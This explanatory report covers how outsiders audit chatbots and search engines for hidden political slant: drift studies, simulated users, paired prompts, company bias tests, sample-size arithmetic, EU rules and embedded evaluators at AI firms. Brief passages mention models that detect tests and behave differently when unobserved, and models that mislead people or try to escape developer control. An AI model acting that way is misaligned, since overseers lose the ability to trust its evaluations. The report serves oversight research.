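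Such a service is useful when private companies also compete for users, but it would be dangerous if it replaced them, because one government would then control both the main source of answers and the officials responsible for checking it.

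## What can audits detect, and what do they miss?

Audits can detect a slant that appears in many answers on a subject the auditors thought to test. They are much worse at finding a slant that is rare, reaches only a few users, or concerns a subject nobody suspected. Outside auditors can seldom tell whether anyone intended the slant. The evaluators who started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 see more, but their announced work is about AI systems that misbehave rather than misuse by the systems' owners.

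An audit is a systematic check of a model by someone other than the team that built it. The main kinds of audit need different amounts of help from the company.

| Kind of audit | Access it needs | Tampering it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions over time | An ordinary account or paid developer access | A sudden change, such as an edited system prompt |
| Paired prompts that swap the political side | The same | A steady slant in how the model treats two sides |
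| Simulated users in different places | Many accounts and internet addresses | Different answers for different groups |
| Inspection of weights and training | The model's files, training data and reward rules | A slant that someone added in training |
| Review of internal change records | Prompt histories, approvals and staff to question | Who ordered a change, and why |

### Watching for changes

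For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions, mostly about the US presidential election, and worded each one in 22 ways, for instance by adding "I am a Democrat". They put the resulting 12,000 or more questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Some of the questions had answers that should change with the news. If a model began to answer any of the others differently, the most likely cause was a change to the model or its safeguards.

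The answers drifted gradually and sometimes shifted abruptly. Some shifts matched updates that companies had announced, but others had no known explanation. Most were mild but persisted across many questions. An audit like this can reveal a change that a company didn't announce, but not the reason for it. A developer might have adjusted a safeguard after a televised debate, or someone might have made the change to help a candidate.

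Auditors also have to start early, because they cannot go back and question a chatbot as it was months ago. A slant that was already present when the audit began will not show up as a change.

### Simulated users

A company could give different answers to different people, so some auditors imitate users in several places at once. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) built bots that opened a browser, typed at human speed and scrolled through the results. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament election, the bots searched from home internet addresses in five countries. Before that year's US presidential election, they searched from 15 counties. They asked neutral questions such as whom to vote for.

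The bots collected about 4,360 pages of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The researchers gathered only 205 answers from ChatGPT and Copilot, some of them by hand, so the audit is much better evidence about search engines than about chatbots.

In Europe, the radical right's share of political mentions in Google's results was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 points above its share of the vote at the previous election, and 17 points above its share of news coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls and past election results would predict, but not more than the news media did. In the United States, Google gave the two parties similar visibility, but 83% of the issues in its results matter more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which most voters care about, the figure was 62%.

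These numbers don't show that Google favoured anyone. Damião and colleagues counted mentions regardless of tone, so a headline warning against a far-right party counted the same as one praising it. They list several possible causes, including what people search for, what they click on, how good parties are at getting their pages ranked highly, and deliberate adjustment by the company. From outside the company, they could not tell these causes apart.

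In Europe, all four search engines leaned the same way, which suggests a common cause more than a secret change by one company, although DuckDuckGo and Yahoo get most of their results from Bing and so are not really independent. In the United States, only Google strongly favoured Republican issues, so an investigator looking for a decision by one company would do better to start there than in Europe.

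Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier audits exaggerated how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda because they asked only a few questions and relied on people to judge the answers. Their system wrote 6,000 questions, based partly on Kremlin propaganda and partly on news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

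No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin websites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's claims, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them. A company could therefore pick the measure that makes its model look best. The researchers and their partners also used the system to check what chatbots told Americans about how and where to vote in 2026. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish, which an audit in English alone would have missed.

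Greene and Shapiro knew what to look for because the Kremlin publishes its narratives, but nobody has a list of the views an AI company's owner might secretly want to promote.

### Swapping the political side

Paired prompts avoid part of this problem. The auditor makes the same request about two matching subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right, and compares the answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* pairs Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with gun rights, and has the model write for and against each. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique.

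A second model checks each pair of answers for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats for one side only, and rates how helpful each answer is. Both scores are necessary because a model could easily score well on either one with bad answers. A model that hedged everything would be consistent but useless, while one that wrote enthusiastic propaganda for whichever side the user named would be rated very helpful even though every answer was one-sided.

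| Model | Consistent rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The researchers then trained the slant out of Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. For some prompts, they gave the highest reward to answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and multiplied that reward by a helpfulness score so that neutral but unhelpful answers earned little. For others, they rewarded helpfulness alone. About 500 prompts of each type were enough for the model to rank above every commercial model in the test.

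Some of the gain may come from learning what automated graders score highly, since the training and the test used the same list of techniques. But a different company's model graded the test, and the trained model also did better on tests that other researchers designed. The method probably gives developers a cheap way to make a model more balanced, but it doesn't affect developers who don't want to.

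The scores measure how inconsistent a model is, but on their own they don't show which side benefits or whether anyone planned the inconsistency. Paired prompts also work only on topics with two recognisable sides. If a model is slanted on how governments should regulate AI companies, there might be no obvious opposing prompt to use for comparison.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic also test their own models for political bias. Each company designs and runs its tests and decides what to publish, so the tests are not audits, but they show what the company looks for.

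OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

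On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged prompts caused the most bias, and charged liberal prompts caused more than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If 0.5% of answers were about politics, roughly the share in Claude's conversations, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 2% of political answers were biased. If ChatGPT gave a billion answers a day, 0.01% would be 100,000 of them. The test leaves out web search, so it would miss a slant in the choice of sources.

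Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a larger test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Its main score measures whether the model engages equally well with both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic warns that such prompts can noticeably change the results. The test covers only single replies, mostly on American politics.

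Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Because these scores are so close to the maximum, the test now reveals little about differences between the leading models. It can still detect a large decline, and outsiders can check the results because Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions.

Several leading models score above 90% on Anthropic's test, while no commercial model in the table above reaches 50% for consistent rhetoric. The model versions differ, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the tests measure. A model can write essays of equal length and quality for both sides and still add more caveats to one side's essay.

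### No agreed neutral point

These disagreements have no purely technical solution. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. When people graded pairs of answers for even-handedness in a similar test, they agreed with each other 85% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time, but that may only mean that they share tendencies. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but had not done what the user asked.

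Suppose one of five parties in a country has 5% of the vote in polls but gets 15% of the news coverage. An assistant that treated all parties alike would give it 20% of the mentions. One that followed the polls would give it 5%, and one that followed the news 15%. Each baseline is defensible, so a company accused of slant could defend itself with whichever one made its assistant look neutral.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, cite studies in which a model's apparent political position changed with the phrasing of the question, the format and order of the answers, and the user's identity. In their own test, they showed models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, asked about each post in seven ways, and discarded the cases where the model contradicted itself. This makes the results steadier but also removes the cases where a model tells different people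 different things.

An auditor doesn't need to define neutrality to detect tampering. The best comparison is the same model without the suspected change. The New York Times showed that Grok's answers had shifted by comparing them under xAI's successive prompts, and that finding holds wherever one thinks the political centre is.

### How many conversations an auditor would need

Some slants appear only occasionally, so an auditor who reads random conversations has to read enough of them. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The chance that n random conversations include no such remark is (1 − 0.034)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this has to fall to 5%:

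n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.034) = about 87

If the company slants its answers to only 1% of users, such as undecided voters in one region, the remark appears in 0.034% of all conversations, and the auditor needs about 8,800 conversations.

An auditor whose sample includes a slanted conversation may still not recognise it, because in a single chat a friendly sentence about basic income looks like an ordinary answer. Suppose an untouched assistant makes such remarks in 1% of conversations, just because the subject comes up. A sample of 87 of its conversations would then have a 58% chance of containing at least one, so an auditor who raised the alarm at the first example would wrongly flag the untouched assistant more than half the time.

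The auditor therefore has to compare rates against a baseline. If the hidden instruction raises the rate from 1% to 4.4%, telling apart the versions with and without it takes about 360 conversations with each. (This accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference.) If the instruction applies to only 1% of users, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.034%, and the comparison takes about 1.4 million conversations with each version.

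Grading mistakes create the same problem. Osman and colleagues had people check their automated grader, which had judged the model's position correctly in 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments. If a grader is wrong about one answer in five, an audit could easily miss a slant that appears in one answer in thirty.

Choosing good questions helps more than reading more conversations. Velez and colleagues estimated that their assistant took about 11% of its opportunities to mention basic income. An auditor who asked only about jobs, taxes and automation would need just 26 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a remark. An auditor who knew which users the company had singled out could compare them with everyone else, and would again need a few hundred conversations. But both methods require the auditor to suspect what the company is promoting and to whom.

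### Whether auditors see what users see

Real conversations would be the best material for audits, but they are private. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes Anthropic's partial solution. Three research groups each received results from about 250,000 conversations without seeing any transcripts or users' identities. In a sample that large, the slant aimed at 1% of users would appear in about 85 conversations. Because the researchers could not read the conversations, they would have to rely on Anthropic's own software to find those 85. The samples also excluded business customers.

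Auditors can avoid the privacy problem by using bots that pose as users, but a new account has no chat history. A company that chose its targets based on months of past chats would probably never target the bots.

Models also adapt their answers to who seems to be asking. Cen and colleagues found that every model they examined for this changed its answers to some extent when the user mentioned a political party or an ethnic group. Gemini's answers changed the most and GPT's the least. An auditor who gives no personal details therefore misses the answers that users who do give them would get. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model can also pass every test that auditors run and still behave differently in situations they did not test.

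Finally, the audited model may not be the one people use. Damião and colleagues collected many of ChatGPT's answers through OpenAI's interface for developers, which is cheap and convenient but bypasses the app and its system prompt. Auditing Grok this way in July 2025 would have missed the instructions that skewed only the public version's answers.

A regulator could compute a fingerprint of an approved model, a short code that changes if any of the weights change, and check it against the model on the company's servers. This would catch a swapped model, but not a new system prompt or a slanted choice of search results. Publishing the system prompt helps only if the published version is complete.

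### Looking inside the company

An auditor who can examine how a model was trained doesn't have to infer a slant from its answers alone. They might easily find a rule in the company's files that rewarded praise for a policy, or a filter that removed criticism of it. But training data can run to trillions of words, and a slant may come from thousands of small decisions by the people who rated answers. The model's weights are harder to interpret. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in them that correspond to a subject or a style, but they can't yet list all the opinions a model will express.

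Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late and leave out too much. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. This is also true of political tampering. Months of outside testing can only suggest such tampering, but an auditor could establish it in an afternoon from a history of every prompt that names who wrote and approved each edit.

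Records are also the only kind of evidence here that bears directly on intent. But an owner can give an order by telephone, and the people who keep the records work for the owner, so an auditor would also need to question staff.

### Europe's audit law

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires companies that run online platforms or search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year whether their services endanger elections or public debate, and to reduce the risks they find. An independent auditor checks each company's compliance every year, though the company chooses and pays the auditor. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

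The Act also requires platforms to let qualified researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. Since October 2025, vetted researchers can also apply through national regulators for internal data if they need it to study risks to society. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

The European Commission has used these powers against X. It opened a case in December 2023, and in January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its feed algorithm and recent changes to it, and to keep documents about any changes it made during the rest of that year. This is the clearest example of a regulator demanding records of algorithm changes, which no outside researcher could have obtained.

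In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, using misleading blue checkmarks, and keeping a poor public archive of advertisements. X has challenged the fine in court. The decision did not find that X had slanted its feed, and the Commission continued to investigate the algorithm separately. In January 2026 it extended that investigation to cover X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok.

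The first penalty took two years, and it concerned the access auditors need rather than anything they had found. That is too slow to protect a particular election. But an owner who knows a regulator may later read the company's documents has a reason to hesitate before ordering a slant.

How the law applies to chatbots is less clear. Damião and colleagues argue that it clearly covers language models, but its strictest duties apply only to services that the Commission has designated as very large. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. Even if a designation covered search, a company could argue that answers written without a web search come from a different service.

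### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two American companies voluntarily gave outsiders internal access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff now have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

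On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls well short of that. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, for example. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

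The companies can all remove material from the reports, on somewhat different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What assessors can reveal about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
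| Main subject so far | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models subvert human control | Whether OpenAI's tests catch bad behaviour by models |

Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reviews, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR wrote its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although the company removed nothing.

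Yet the right to redact can matter a lot even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If a company redacted a report on political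 slant in the same way, readers might learn that the assessors were worried but not which answers worried them.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

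None of the assignments in the table covers political manipulation by a model's owner. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect "manipulation", meaning manipulation by a model that has learned to mislead people. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) examines whether models try to escape their developers' control. A chatbot that secretly promoted a policy on its owner's orders would be doing what its developer wanted, so it could pass Apollo's assessment.

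Goodfire's researchers analyse the inside of OpenAI's models, which could in principle help to find a political slant. But their assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own staff and is meant to monitor and correct training. The closest thing to a political review is Anthropic's work with three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on how Claude handles free expression and political conversations. Anthropic describes this as a review of the model's behaviour, not of who inside the company can change it.

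Widening the assessors' scope would not be hard in principle. They already have desks in the building, and a list of prompt changes is less commercially sensitive than training details. The rules about contact with staff would be a bigger obstacle. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore learn of the contact before an unapproved engineer could discuss a secret political instruction with Apollo.
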